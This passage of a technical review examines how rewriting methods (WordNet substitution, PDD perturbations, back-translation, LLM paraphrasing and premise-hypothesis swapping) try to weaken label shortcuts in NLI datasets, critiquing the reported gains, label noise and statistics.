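A program can sometimes work out the new label from how the new word relates to the old one. *Mitigating Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Through Automatic Contextual Data Augmentation* (Mersinias and Valvis, 2022) tries this with a method called ACDA, which goes through the nouns in the hypothesis one at a time, replaces each with a synonym, an antonym, a broader term or a narrower term, and then assigns a label by rule. Despite the word "contextual" in the title, ACDA takes these replacements from WordNet rather than a masked language model.

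| Original label | Synonym or broader term | Narrower term | Antonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Neutral | Neutral | Discard | Discard |
| Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction | Discard |

For example, if a premise entails "A couple is playing with a dog outside", the rules correctly keep the entailment label when "dog" becomes "animal" and change it to neutral when "dog" becomes "corgi", since the dog may be another breed. But the rule for broader terms is unreliable when the original label is neutral or contradiction. Changing "corgi" back to "dog" restores the entailed hypothesis, but the rule would label it neutral. A premise about a cat on a couch contradicts "A dog is on the couch" but entails "An animal is on the couch". The rule would label the second hypothesis a contradiction too. Mersinias and Valvis accept that the rules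 sometimes fail and expect about as many disputed labels as human annotators produce. They do not report checking a sample.

Mersinias and Valvis generated up to ten new pairs from each original, which enlarged the training set about tenfold. They also kept each original and its rewrites together during training and changed the loss function, so that the model would learn to tell near-identical examples apart. Accuracy rose for all five models. BERT-Tiny gained the most, from 78.86 to 82.01 percent on SNLI and from 65.24 to 69.06 percent on MultiNLI. ELECTRA-small, the most accurate of the five, gained only 0.80 points on SNLI and 0.37 on MultiNLI. They did not test the three changes separately, so the gains may come from the new loss function or from training on ten times as much data. They also used the ordinary test sets, where a model can improve while still relying on shortcuts.

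The paper's evidence on shortcuts consists of 12 handwritten pairs, all of which the original ELECTRA-small got wrong. After training with ACDA, the model got eight right. The score should perhaps be ten, because two hypotheses that specify what kind of surgery two doctors are performing are labelled neutral in the paper's first list of pairs and entailment in its second. The ACDA-trained model answered neutral for both, which is correct because the premise doesn't specify the kind of surgery.

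But the improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the set contains only pairs the original model got wrong. That model therefore scores zero, and almost any retrained model would do better. The original model answered "contradiction" for 11 of the 12 pairs, while the retrained one answered "entailment" for nine and never "contradiction". Seven of the pairs are entailments in the first list, so always answering "entailment" would have scored seven.

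### Rewriting pairs until a cue stops predicting the label

Guo, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Debias NLU Datasets via Training-free Perturbations*, returned to masked language models but chose which pairs to rewrite by their labels. Their method, PDD, aims to even out the labels among pairs that share a cue. "Training-free" means the masked language model needs no further training, whereas Wu and colleagues had fine-tuned a text generator for a similar purpose. PDD does train two smaller models, one to predict labels from hypotheses alone and one to check the rewrites.

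The first step is to choose the features by hand. For MultiNLI, Guo and colleagues chose three kinds:

- the label that a hypothesis-only model predicts
- word overlap above 80 percent, meaning that more than 80 percent of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise
- individual words

The program then computes the z-statistic of each feature for each of the three labels. If any of the three is above 20 or below −20, it goes through the pairs that have the feature and rewrites those with an offending label. What it does depends on the direction of the imbalance:

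- If the label is too common among these pairs, the program rewrites the pair so that the feature disappears. The new pair replaces the original.
- If the label is too rare, the program rewrites the rest of the pair and keeps the feature. It adds the new pair and keeps the original as well.

In both cases, the new pair has the same label as the original. The program recomputes z after each rewrite and moves on to the next feature when all three values are between −20 and 20.

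Suppose a word occurs in 3,000 pairs, of which 2,000 are contradictions, 500 are entailments and 500 are neutral. The z-statistic is 38.7 for contradiction and −19.4 for each of the other two labels, so the program rewrites only contradictions. Each rewrite removes the word from one contradiction, which raises the share of the other two labels. After 844 rewrites, z for contradiction drops just below 20 and the program stops. The word now occurs in 2,156 pairs, of which 54 percent are still contradictions.

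The cue is weaker but remains, because a threshold of 20 is lenient for words that are not very common. If a word occurs in 10,000 pairs, up to about 43 percent of them can share one label, and if it occurs in 1,000 pairs, up to 63 percent can. A word in 200 pairs or fewer can never exceed the threshold, even if all of them are contradictions. The threshold is much stricter for the hypothesis-only feature, since the hypothesis-only model predicts a label for every pair in the dataset. If it predicts "contradiction" for 130,000 pairs, at most 36 percent of them can actually be contradictions when the program stops.

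The two operations work because z² is proportional to n(p − p0)², where n is the number of pairs with the feature, p is the share that have the label and p0 is 1/3. Adding pairs with that label changes this quantity at the rate (p − p0)(2 − p − p0). The second factor is always positive, so adding such pairs reduces z² when the label is too rare, and removing them reduces it when the label is too common. (The last line of the proof by Guo and colleagues has the sign reversed, but their conclusion is correct.) The result applies to one label at a time. Guo and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a rewrite that reduces z² for one label can increase it for another, especially in tasks with many labels.

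### Masks, prompts and the filter

The program rewrites a sentence by hiding some words and having a large multilingual masked language model fill the gaps. The words it hides depend on the feature.

| Feature | To remove the feature | To keep the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only prediction | Hide words in the hypothesis | Hide words in the premise |
| High word overlap | Hide words that the sentences share | Hide words that they do not share |
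| Individual word | Hide the word and some others | Hide only other words |

The method hides 25 percent of the words for the individual-word feature and 40 percent for the other two features. Unlike the 2020 recipe, it can change the premise as well as the hypothesis and can hide function words.

The masked language model's input also indicates the label. The program puts a question mark after the premise, then "Yes" for entailment, "Maybe" for neutral or "No" for contradiction, and then the hypothesis. The model was trained on ordinary text containing many questions and answers, so "No" should steer it towards words that make the sentences conflict.

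The hint is not always enough, so the program generates several candidates and runs each one through a BERT-base model trained on the original dataset. It keeps the candidate for which this model assigns the highest probability to the intended label. The filter only ranks the candidates, so the top-ranked one enters the training set even if all of them are bad.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the method with the premise "He is sleeping" and the hypothesis "Nobody sleeps", a contradiction. "Nobody" is too common among contradictions, so the program hides it, along with "sleeping" in the premise. The masked language model receives "He is BLANK? No. BLANK sleeps." From the model's guesses, the filter picks the premise "He is awake" and the hypothesis "He sleeps." This pair is still a contradiction and no longer contains "nobody", so it replaces the original.

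In the opposite case, the premise "Everyone stays" entails "Nobody leaves." Entailments with "nobody" are too rare, so the program keeps that word and hides "everyone" and "leaves". The input is "BLANK stays? Yes. Nobody BLANK." The language model fills in the blanks to give the premise "Nobody stays" and the hypothesis "Nobody remains", and the program adds this pair to the dataset alongside the original. Training on both pairs should make a model rely more on the premise when the hypothesis contains "nobody".

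The first rewrite, "He sleeps", loses "nobody" but keeps a second cue, "sleeps", because words about sleep are also a sign of contradiction. PDD may deal with that word later if its z is high enough. The filter could make this problem worse, because it was trained on the original dataset and presumably relies on the same shortcuts. It may assign a higher probability to contradiction if the rewrite contains another typical contradiction word.

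Real rewrites are messier than these examples. An appendix to the paper gives six from MultiNLI, and at least two have the wrong label. In one, the original premise says that Muller and his staff can be expected not to cause any more disturbances, which contradicts the hypothesis "Muller will most likely cause more trouble." The program hides "not" and the masked language model fills the gap with "her". The garbled new premise suggests that Muller will cause more trouble, but the label is still contradiction. In the other, the premise "They were cleaning the pace all right" is labeled as entailing "They are pushing the car." Guo and colleagues report no human check of the labels, so it is unclear how common these mistakes are.

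### What PDD gained

PDD enlarged MultiNLI's training set from 391,120 to 594,220 pairs, which took about 30 hours on a single graphics card. Replacing a pair does not change the total, so the roughly 203,000 added pairs must be extra copies made for labels that were too rare.

Guo and colleagues then trained BERT-base on the new dataset and averaged five runs. On the development pairs of MNLI-hard, the MultiNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, accuracy rose from 76.42 to 79.12 percent for the matched genres and from 77.71 to 80.06 for the mismatched ones. On the full matched development set, it rose by only 0.75 points, from 84.06 to 84.81. Judging by the accuracy of hypothesis-only models, the hard pairs make up at least 40 percent of that set, so their gain alone should have raised the full score by more than a point. Accuracy on the easy pairs therefore probably fell slightly.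 On HANS, accuracy rose from 63.25 to 68.96 percent.

Baseline HANS scores for BERT-base vary widely between research groups, and Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, found that HANS scores for several training methods also varied by about three to four points between runs of the same method. If the runs of Guo and colleagues varied by four points, the standard error of the difference between two five-run averages would be about 2.5 points. Their 5.7-point gain on HANS would be a little over twice that, so it is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

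Unlike the 2020 experiment, this one has some controls for the amount of data. Guo and colleagues compared PDD with EDA, which makes random word-level edits, and with back-translation. They also left out parts of the method one at a time and set PDD's threshold to 0, which produced about 740,000 pairs.

| Training data | MNLI-hard, matched | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI alone | 76.42 | 63.25 |
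| With EDA | 74.87 | 62.98 |
| With back-translation | 77.1 | 64.7 |
| PDD | 79.12 | 68.96 |
| PDD with a threshold of 0 | 78.94 | 68.43 |
| PDD without individual words | 78.56 | 67.58 |
| PDD without word overlap | 78.80 | 66.49 |
| PDD without hypothesis-only predictions | 76.70 | 64.52 |
| PDD without the filter | 74.87 | 56.96 |

More data alone does not explain the gains, since EDA lowered both scores and back-translation raised them much less than PDD did. A threshold of 0 would remove the chosen cues more thoroughly, but it did not help. Guo and colleagues suggest that the extra pairs brought in unknown biases. Alternatively, each additional rewrite may add some label noise that eventually outweighs the benefit of a more even split.

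The filter matters most. Without it, the model scored 1.6 points lower on MNLI-hard and 6.3 lower on HANS than one trained on MultiNLI alone. This suggests that a masked language model does not reliably keep the label, even with a hint. Guo and colleagues did not test PDD without the hint, so the experiment does not show how much the hint contributes.

Leaving out the hypothesis-only feature lowered the HANS score by 4.4 points, while leaving out word overlap, the shortcut HANS was built to test, lowered it by only 2.5. Guo and colleagues conclude that the features are not independent. The larger drop may also be because the hypothesis-only feature covers the whole dataset and comes first, so leaving it out probably removes a large share of the rewrites. Many of these rewrites pair an unchanged hypothesis with a new premise, which could teach a model to rely more on the premise in general.

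### Stronger models and other datasets

PDD helped stronger models less. The gain on HANS was 3.79 points for RoBERTa-base, 2.83 for RoBERTa-large and 1.40 for ALBERT-xxlarge, another large pretrained model. On MNLI-hard, no model gained as much as a point, and ALBERT-xxlarge lost 0.15 points on the mismatched pairs. These models started with higher scores, so they had less to gain, and wrong labels may do more harm when a model already answers most pairs correctly.

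Guo and colleagues also tested BERT-base on seven datasets that it had not trained on. Accuracy rose on six of them and fell by 1.06 points on SICK, for an average gain of 1.24 points across all seven. Much of that average comes from a gain of 3.97 points on RTE, whose development set has only 277 pairs, so the model got just 11 more answers right. The gain of 1.41 points on WNLI, a set of 71 pairs about what pronouns refer to, amounts to one more correct answer.

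### Adding product-of-experts training

PDD changes only the data, so it can be combined with methods that change how the model learns. One of these is product-of-experts training, which uses a second model that has access only to the shortcut. For the hypothesis-only shortcut, this is a BERT-base model given only the hypothesis. Training multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label, rescales the products to add up to 1, and adjusts the main model to bring the combined prediction closer to the correct label.

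Suppose the hypothesis is "Nobody is doing tricks", the correct label is contradiction, and the second model gives that label a probability of 90 percent. If the main model gives every label the same probability, the combined prediction is also 90 percent contradiction. This is already nearly right, so the main model learns little from the pair. It learns more from pairs where the shortcut points to the wrong label. Only the main model is used at test time.

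On the original MultiNLI data, product-of-experts training raised the HANS score to 68.84 percent, about the same as with PDD. Combining the two methods raised it to 72.86, so they seem to correct partly different mistakes. On matched MNLI-hard, however, the combination scored 79.88, only 0.76 points higher than PDD alone. It also reduced accuracy on the full matched development set to 83.14 percent, 1.67 points below PDD alone and 0.92 below the baseline.

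For the word-overlap shortcut, Guo and colleagues used a different second model, which was given the words of both sentences in scrambled order. The best scores on MNLI-hard and HANS may therefore come from two separately trained models rather than one that resists both shortcuts.

### The order of the features and who chooses them

PDD balances its three kinds of features one at a time, starting with the highest z-statistic: hypothesis-only predictions, then word overlap, then individual words. The published procedure does not return to earlier features, although later rewrites can upset their balance. For example, replacing a word in the last stage may change what the hypothesis-only model predicts or how many words the two sentences share. Guo and colleagues did not report training a new hypothesis-only model on the finished dataset, which would have shown how many cues were left.

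Someone also has to specify the features beforehand, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. PDD can identify individual words associated with a label only because they set it to check individual words. It would miss a cue consisting of two words in a particular order, unless one of the three features happened to reflect it.

Later methods automate more of this. *RAZOR* (2024) scores each text by how strongly it shows shortcuts, rewrites the highest-scoring texts and keeps only rewrites that agree with the label. Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, use a large language model both to find the biased features and to rewrite the data. They aim for each value of a feature to occur equally often with every label, which means a z of 0. They calculate the smallest number of rewrites that would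 achieve this, and the model gets up to three attempts at each rewrite.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, which is much larger than BERT, using 10,000 MultiNLI pairs along with data for other tasks. Its HANS score rose from 69.4 to 72.3 percent, while accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.3 to 83.8. Accuracy on SNLI, which was not in the training data, rose from 71.2 to 75.2. Gemma-2-9B, trained on the data that Llama had rewritten, gained only 1.5 points on HANS. These differences are larger than the variation between runs, which was at most 0.6 points on these tests. The shortcut problem therefore persisted in larger models, and the gains from rewriting remained modest.

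A program that selects cues by their high z-statistics may also rewrite pairs to remove a cue that the model ignores. Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether a classifier relied on particular surface patterns in MultiNLI. They had a language model propose patterns and write a short piece of code to detect each one, then used statistical tests to select ten that were associated with a label. Another language model edited pairs to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier became significantly less confident in the label associated with the pattern, Ravuru and Srivastava concluded that it had been relying on the pattern. Of 100 edited pairs they checked, 94 kept the correct label.

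BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although the odds of a contradiction were about ten times higher with this pattern than without it. A program guided by label counts alone would rewrite pairs with that pattern and risk adding wrong labels for no benefit. An edit often removes several patterns at once, so the effect of each one may be smaller than it appears in this test. The search also misses shortcuts that a simple rule cannot describe, such as a topic or a style of writing.

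## Paraphrasing the hypothesis

Replacing single words leaves the structure of the hypothesis intact, and the new word often means something else. Back-translation rewrites the whole sentence by translating it into another language and back. In the 2020 experiment by Liu and colleagues, it produced the most accurate labels of the four rewrites and the largest gain on HANS. It removed almost none of the hypothesis-only cues, probably because many of them are part of the meaning that a good paraphrase keeps.

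### The 2020 recipe

Back-translation was already an established method by then. *QANet* (2018), which introduced a reading-comprehension system, translated its training texts into French and back, producing 25 paraphrases of each sentence to choose from. *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification* (2024) describes back-translation as a popular way to paraphrase text before large language models.

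Liu and colleagues paraphrased hypotheses by translating them into German and back with two ready-made translation models. The German-to-English model used beam search with a size of 5. It built the English sentence piece by piece and kept only the five most probable partial sentences at each step, ending with five complete candidates. The program then picked one candidate at random and paired it with the original premise and label.

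In SNLI, a premise about a man doing tricks on a skateboard contradicts the hypothesis "Nobody is doing tricks." A natural German translation of the hypothesis is "Niemand macht Tricks." German has no separate verb form for "is doing", and "niemand" can mean "nobody" or "no one", so the candidate paraphrases might include "Nobody does tricks" and "No one is doing tricks". Sometimes the sentence structure changes too, and "There are animals outdoors" might come back as "Animals are outside."

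These paraphrases keep the correct label, but they also keep the cue. The hypothesis about tricks still has a negation, and the one about animals still has the generic word that tends to mark an entailment. Dropping the negation would be a translation error. A paraphrase may replace "nobody" with "no one", but BERT's training text uses both in similar contexts, so the model can easily treat them alike.

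Liu and colleagues do not mention discarding candidates that match the original. A short hypothesis may well be unchanged after translation and back-translation, which would add a duplicate to the training set. They also do not describe a filter for bad translations, although *Data Augmentation Approaches in Natural Language Processing* lists an earlier project that used a classifier for this.

Even without a filter, the annotators agreed with the assigned label for 92.9 percent of the sampled paraphrases, about the same as for MultiNLI's original pairs. If that rate held for the whole set, about 28,000 of the 392,702 paraphrased pairs would have the wrong label, compared with about 71,000 for synonym replacement. Many of the 28,000 would have been mislabeled before paraphrasing.

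In the automatic check, the model ensemble agreed with 94.5 percent of the labels. This is higher than its 90.6 percent accuracy on MultiNLI's mismatched pairs, which seems odd for machine-translated text. Agreement was probably higher because the ensemble had trained on the original version of every paraphrased pair, with the same premise and label. The 94.5 percent therefore probably overstates how many of the labels are correct.

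### Gains and losses in the 2020 experiment

| Test | MultiNLI alone | With paraphrases | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI-CD (hypothesis-only cues) | 72.2 | 72.1 | −0.1 |
| PI-SP (hypothesis-only cues) | 73.9 | 74.6 | +0.7 |
| HANS (word overlap) | 63.8 | 66.5 | +2.7 |
| IS-CS (single words) | 65.4 | 66.4 | +1.0 |
| LI-LI (word meaning) | 85.6 | 85.7 | +0.1 |
| LI-TS (swapped sentences) | 82.6 | 83.1 | +0.5 |
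| ST (stress tests) | 63.5 | 64.8 | +1.3 |
| Suite average | 72.4 | 73.3 | +0.9 |
| RTE | 75.4 | 75.8 | +0.4 |
| Diagnostic set | 36.2 | 35.1 | −1.1 |
| SICK | 54.2 | 55.0 | +0.8 |
| SciTail | 66.1 | 65.0 | −1.1 |
| Average of four general tests | 58.0 | 57.7 | −0.3 |
| MultiNLI mismatched | 83.5 | 83.7 | +0.2 |

HANS accounts for more than 40% of the rise in the suite average. HANS scores can vary by several points between runs of the same method, so a 2.7-point gain in the median of three runs could be chance. A 2023 experiment by Guo and colleagues provides some evidence that the gain is real, since back-translation raised BERT-base's HANS score by about 1.5 points.

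Liu and colleagues also say that paraphrasing helps against hypothesis-only patterns, but their evidence is weak. The gain on PI-SP is about three of its 370 pairs, and the score on PI-CD did not improve.

They extend their trade-off explanation to paraphrasing and write that it lowers scores on other adversarial and general tests. Their table does not support this for the adversarial tests, where only the PI-CD score fell, by 0.1 points, or about three pairs in 3,200.

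The losses are in the general tests, where scores on the diagnostic set and SciTail each dropped by 1.1 points, but scores on RTE and SICK improved. The diagnostic score fell by 0.9 to 2.0 points with all four rewrites, so paraphrasing itself may have little to do with that drop.

### What lower word overlap does to a model

A paraphrased hypothesis usually shares fewer words with its premise. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) studied this effect in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* by back-translating every premise and hypothesis in MultiNLI separately, through Spanish or Finnish, and training RoBERTa-large on the result instead of the original data. The training set stayed the same size, so extra data cannot explain any difference. They averaged the results of five runs.

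These are the stress-test scores for the Finnish version:

| Stress test | Trained on original MultiNLI | Trained on back-translated MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 64.9 | 80.6 |
| Negation | 59.1 | 67.8 |
| Length mismatch | 88.4 | 87.7 |
| Misspelling | 86.5 | 86.6 |
| Antonyms | 72.9 | 56.6 |
| Numerical reasoning | 65.7 | 57.2 |

The gain of almost 16 points on the word-overlap test is much larger than any gain in the 2020 suite, but this test covers only one side of the shortcut. It lowers the overlap by appending an always-true clause to the hypothesis, so a model fails if it relies on entailed hypotheses reusing the premise's words. Back-translated training pairs include many counterexamples to that pattern, since they are often entailments with low overlap. To do well on HANS, a model must instead learn that high overlap does not guarantee entailment. Paraphrasing supplies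 few of the high-overlap non-entailments that would teach this, which is a reason to be cautious about the gain on HANS.

The antonym test contains pairs that differ by a word and its opposite. Artetxe and colleagues do not explain the 16-point drop in detail. Perhaps, after separate translation, even sentences that agree often use different words, so the model learns to overlook small differences. Liu and colleagues did not find a drop in their experiment, where the score on the LI-LI test, which includes the same antonym pairs, rose by 0.1. They kept the original pairs in the training set and did not change the premises, which may have prevented the drop. Their suite leaves out the numerical reasoning test, so they could not have detected a similar drop there.

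Back-translation improved the model's accuracy on translated text but not on original English. On the English development pairs of XNLI, a multilingual dataset, accuracy was 92.1 percent with the original training data and 91.4 percent with the version back-translated through Finnish. Professional translators had translated the XNLI premises and hypotheses separately into 14 other languages, and XNLI's creators supplied machine translations of these back into English. Average accuracy across the English originals and these machine translations rose from 77.7 to 82.3 percent.

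The model trained on original data labeled 40.7 percent of the translated pairs neutral, although only a third are. Translation had reduced the overlap, and the model predicted entailment too rarely. Artetxe and colleagues therefore attribute the gain to training text that resembles the test text. They reject the usual explanation that more varied data makes a better model.

### Large language models as paraphrasers

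Large language models can now do the paraphrasing directly. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025) compares several ways of prompting GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, such as asking for one paraphrase at a time or several at once. Paraphrasing and back-translation worked about as well as, or better than, having the models write new examples. But the task was emotion classification, and the comparison did not test for shortcuts.

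Few studies have measured what such paraphrases do to shortcuts in NLI, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 comparison with a large language model as the paraphraser. The closest work is *RAZOR*, the 2024 method that rewrites the texts most likely to contain shortcuts. GPT-3.5-Turbo writes several new hypotheses from the premise and the label. RAZOR then replaces the original hypothesis with the one least likely to contain a shortcut.

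This is looser than paraphrasing, because the new hypothesis only needs to keep the old one's relation to the premise, not its meaning. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", a faithful paraphrase of "The dogs are not running" has to keep the negation. A looser rewrite could be "The dogs are lying on a rug", which still contradicts the premise but has no negation. It could also be "The dogs are sleeping", which replaces the negation with another cue, the word "sleeping".

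The score that selects the texts is crude because it does not record which words a sentence contains. For each word, the program multiplies a tf-idf weight, which is higher for rarer words, by a vector that encodes the word's position. It averages the results over the sentence and compares this average with those of sentences that have a different label. A large difference gives a high score. Two sentences with equally rare words in the same positions therefore get the same score, even if only one of them contains "nobody".

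GPT-3.5-Turbo also checks the labels of its own rewrites, so it may approve its own mistakes. *RAZOR* reports F1 scores (an alternative to accuracy) on MultiNLI and SNLI that are 6.5 percent higher than earlier methods that need no list of known biases. It also halved the number of bias-related terms, but that count describes the training text rather than the model. The F1 scores do not replace a test such as HANS.

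*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports HANS scores. Its method, PEEL, generates several types of edit that should keep the label, and an automatic validator accepts or rejects each edit. PEEL keeps the types that change the model's confidence more than harmless edits do, then drops any type that has too many wrong labels in a small sample. Retraining penalizes the model when its predictions for a text and the edited version differ.

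For BERT-base trained on MultiNLI, one type of rewrite lowered the HANS score from 59.0 to 56.6 percent, while six types together raised it to 62.3. These figures come from three runs, so the 3.3-point gain is about as uncertain as the gain from back-translation.

Alavi also calculates how many wrong labels a rewriting method can afford. The calculation uses a simple linear model with two labels, in which every training example is an accepted edit. The highest tolerable share of wrongly accepted edits is

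δ* = (p − s) / (2p − 1)

Here p is how often the genuine evidence points to the correct label, and s is the probability that the remaining shortcuts would justify giving a label if they all pointed to it. Below δ*, the model still answers correctly when all of those shortcuts point to the wrong label, as long as the genuine evidence is intact.

Suppose the genuine evidence is right 95 percent of the time and the rewrites leave one shortcut that is right 80 percent of the time. The limit is then (0.95 − 0.80) / 0.90, or about 17 percent. Paraphrases would fall below it, with about 7 percent wrong labels in the 2020 human check, but synonym copies would exceed it, with 18 percent. With two such shortcuts, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, so their combined accuracy s rises to 94.1 percent and the limit falls to about 1 percent, which neither method would meet. These numbers are only illustrative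 because real NLI models are far more complicated, but even the most accurate of the four rewrites may have too much label noise if several shortcuts remain.

Other recent projects use language models to create new examples rather than preserve both the meaning and the label of existing ones. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a language model edits the premise to change the label, and in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), one writes new pairs. Text from language models can contain its own cues to the label. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a hypothesis-only BERT model trained on SNLI reached 88 percent accuracy on hypotheses written by GPT-4, compared with 72 percent on SNLI's own.

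### Consistency under paraphrase

Much of the recent work uses paraphrases to test models rather than to train them. If two sentences mean the same thing, a model should give the same answer for both. *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (2023) introduced a set of 1,126 paraphrased entailment pairs, and the models tested changed their answers on 8 to 16 percent of them.

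The hard part is finding paraphrases that really are equivalent. In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) generated variants of a hypothesis and kept those for which the tested model predicted that the original and the variant entail each other. Performance still fell by an average of 12.92 percent on familiar data and 23.71 percent on unfamiliar data. The model may be wrong that two sentences are equivalent, but it is still inconsistent if it then labels them differently. The researchers also searched for variants that cause mistakes, so ordinary paraphrases would probably reduce performance less.

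Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, had people write 7,782 paraphrases of 1,000 problems from two tasks related to NLI. In one task, the model judges whether an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, and in the other, it picks the more plausible explanation of two events. One of the researchers checked every paraphrase.

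They define consistency as the probability that a model is right on both or wrong on both of two paraphrases of the same problem. If θ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, then, averaging over problems (written E),

P_C = E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)]

Two models with 80 percent accuracy can differ in consistency. If a model gets every paraphrase right for 80 percent of the problems and every paraphrase wrong for the rest, its P_C is 1. If it gets four out of five paraphrases right for every problem, its P_C is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, the minimum at that accuracy. On the problems derived from SNLI, RoBERTa-large had an accuracy of 84.6 percent and a P_C of 90.1 percent. By the formula, wording accounts for about 38 percent of the variation in whether its answers were correct.

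Srikanth and colleagues also had GPT-3 and a specialised paraphrasing model generate 7,295 valid paraphrases. On three of the four datasets, RoBERTa was more consistent on these than on the human-written ones. The automatic paraphrases stayed closer to the original wording and grammar, partly because the models were given only the sentence, not its context. Back-translation of the hypothesis has the same limitation, so it probably covers only the milder ways people reword a sentence.

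They found NLI models too strict for checking the paraphrases. They accept, for example, "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a paraphrase of "The man got a discount", because it plays the same role in their problem. Ordinary NLI needs more caution, because a premise that entails the discount may not mention a coupon, so the same rewrite could turn an entailment into a neutral pair.

A model can be highly consistent and still rely on shortcuts. In the same study, a simple word-based classifier had a P_C of 100 percent on the explanation task but an accuracy of 52.4 percent, close to chance. A model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction will also be consistent whenever the paraphrases keep the negation. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that NLI items were more robust to changes in the text when a model could solve them from the hypothesis alone. They recommend reporting robustness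 scores together with a hypothesis-only analysis.

Large language models remain inconsistent too. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) covers NLI and three other tasks. Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, so it needs no correct label. A paraphrase, for example, should leave the output unchanged. The researchers ran about 560,000 tests with 36 kinds of change on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, and the models failed 18 percent of the time on average.

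The follow-up article *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports that only about 62 percent of 937 failures checked by hand were real. If that share holds for all the failures, the true failure rate is about 11 percent. All three models are also old by 2026 standards.

More recently, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on other tasks, namely factual questions and mathematics. Paraphrasing usually changed overall accuracy only a little, because some answers became right as others became wrong, but the mismatch rate between paraphrases reached more than 23 percent. The models often answered at least one version of a question correctly, and letting a model paraphrase the question itself recovered some of the lost answers.

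The alternative is to train for consistency, as *RoParQ* (2025) does for multiple-choice questions. It measures consistency by taking the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across three versions of each question, averaging this over the dataset, and taking the negative base-2 logarithm. An average deviation of 0.25 scores 2 and one of 0.125 scores 3, so each extra point means the average deviation has halved.

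## Swapping premise and hypothesis

Swapping the premise and hypothesis changes only their order, so the program needs no dictionary or translation model. Working out the new label is the hard part. In the 2020 experiment by Liu and colleagues, the swap gave the highest average across the test suite of the four rewrites, but there was no sign that it weakened the hypothesis-only shortcut, the one it was meant to target.

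### How a swap affects the label

Contradiction is symmetric. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts "Two dogs are running through a field", and the reverse holds too.

Entailment usually holds in only one direction. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, give the example of "Two people are surfing in the ocean", which entails "There are people outside." The swapped pair is neutral, because people outside may be doing something else. A swapped entailment pair is still an entailment only if the two sentences entail each other, as with "Nobody is doing tricks" and "No one is doing tricks".

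Swapping a neutral pair can turn it into an entailment if the original hypothesis is more specific than the premise. In an example from *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?* (Wang, Sun and Xing, 2018), the premise "I bought books" doesn't settle whether the hypothesis "I bought 5 books" is true, but anyone who bought five books did buy books. Other neutral pairs stay neutral. If some puppies are running to catch a stick, two dogs may or may not be running through a field.

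| Original label | Possible labels after the swap |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Entailment | Neutral or entailment |
| Neutral | Neutral or entailment |

The last two rows have no "contradiction" because swapping such a pair back would have to give a contradiction again.

All of this assumes that both sentences describe the same situation. In the data of Minervini and Riedel, one pair labeled a contradiction is "A man in a suit walks through a train station" and "Two boys ride skateboard." Both could be true of different scenes, and they conflict only if they describe the same photo. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) calls this assumption reference determinacy and links it to some of the disagreement between human annotators. An annotator who does not make the assumption might well label such a pair neutral, in either order.

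### Relabelling with a stronger model

Liu and colleagues swapped the premise and hypothesis in each pair of MultiNLI's training set. They kept the label for contradictions, about a third of the pairs, and used an ensemble of RoBERTa-large models to label the rest. The ensemble had trained on MultiNLI, SNLI, DNLI (examples from other language tasks recast as NLI pairs) and ANLI (pairs that people wrote to make models fail). Together the four datasets have about 1.35 million training pairs, more than three times as many as MultiNLI alone.

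A swapped entailment or neutral pair cannot be a contradiction, but Liu and colleagues do not mention preventing the ensemble from labeling one as such, which it sometimes does. On LI-TS, the suite's swapped pairs, the ensemble misjudged whether a pair was a contradiction 10.8 percent of the time, although some of those errors were on true contradictions, whose labels the recipe copies.

Human annotators agreed with 84.0 percent of the sampled labels, slightly more than for synonym replacement and less than for the other two rewrites. At that rate, about 63,000 of the 392,702 swapped pairs would have the wrong label. Swapped copies still raised the suite average, while synonym copies with similar label noise lowered it, so the noise rate alone does not determine whether a rewrite helps.

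### Why swapping might dilute the cues

Workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label, but the premises came from existing texts, and each premise normally appears with one hypothesis per label. The words in a premise therefore reveal almost nothing about the label. A swap puts these words in the hypothesis position, where the model has learned to use words as cues.

Suppose a word occurs in 1,000 hypotheses, 60 percent of them in contradictions, and in 1,000 premises, a third of them in contradictions. After the program adds the swapped copies, the word occurs in 2,000 hypotheses, about 47 percent of them in contradictions, and its z-statistic falls from 17.9 to 12.6. The cue weakens but remains because the original pairs stay in the training set. A word that is rare in premises would keep nearly all of its predictive value.

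The swapped contradictions also keep their cue words, which move to the premise. "Nobody is doing tricks" would be the hypothesis of one contradiction and the premise of another. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever "nobody" occurs in either sentence gets both right, and it now has twice as many examples from which to learn that rule. It would also give the same answer for such a pair in either order.

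### The 2020 scores

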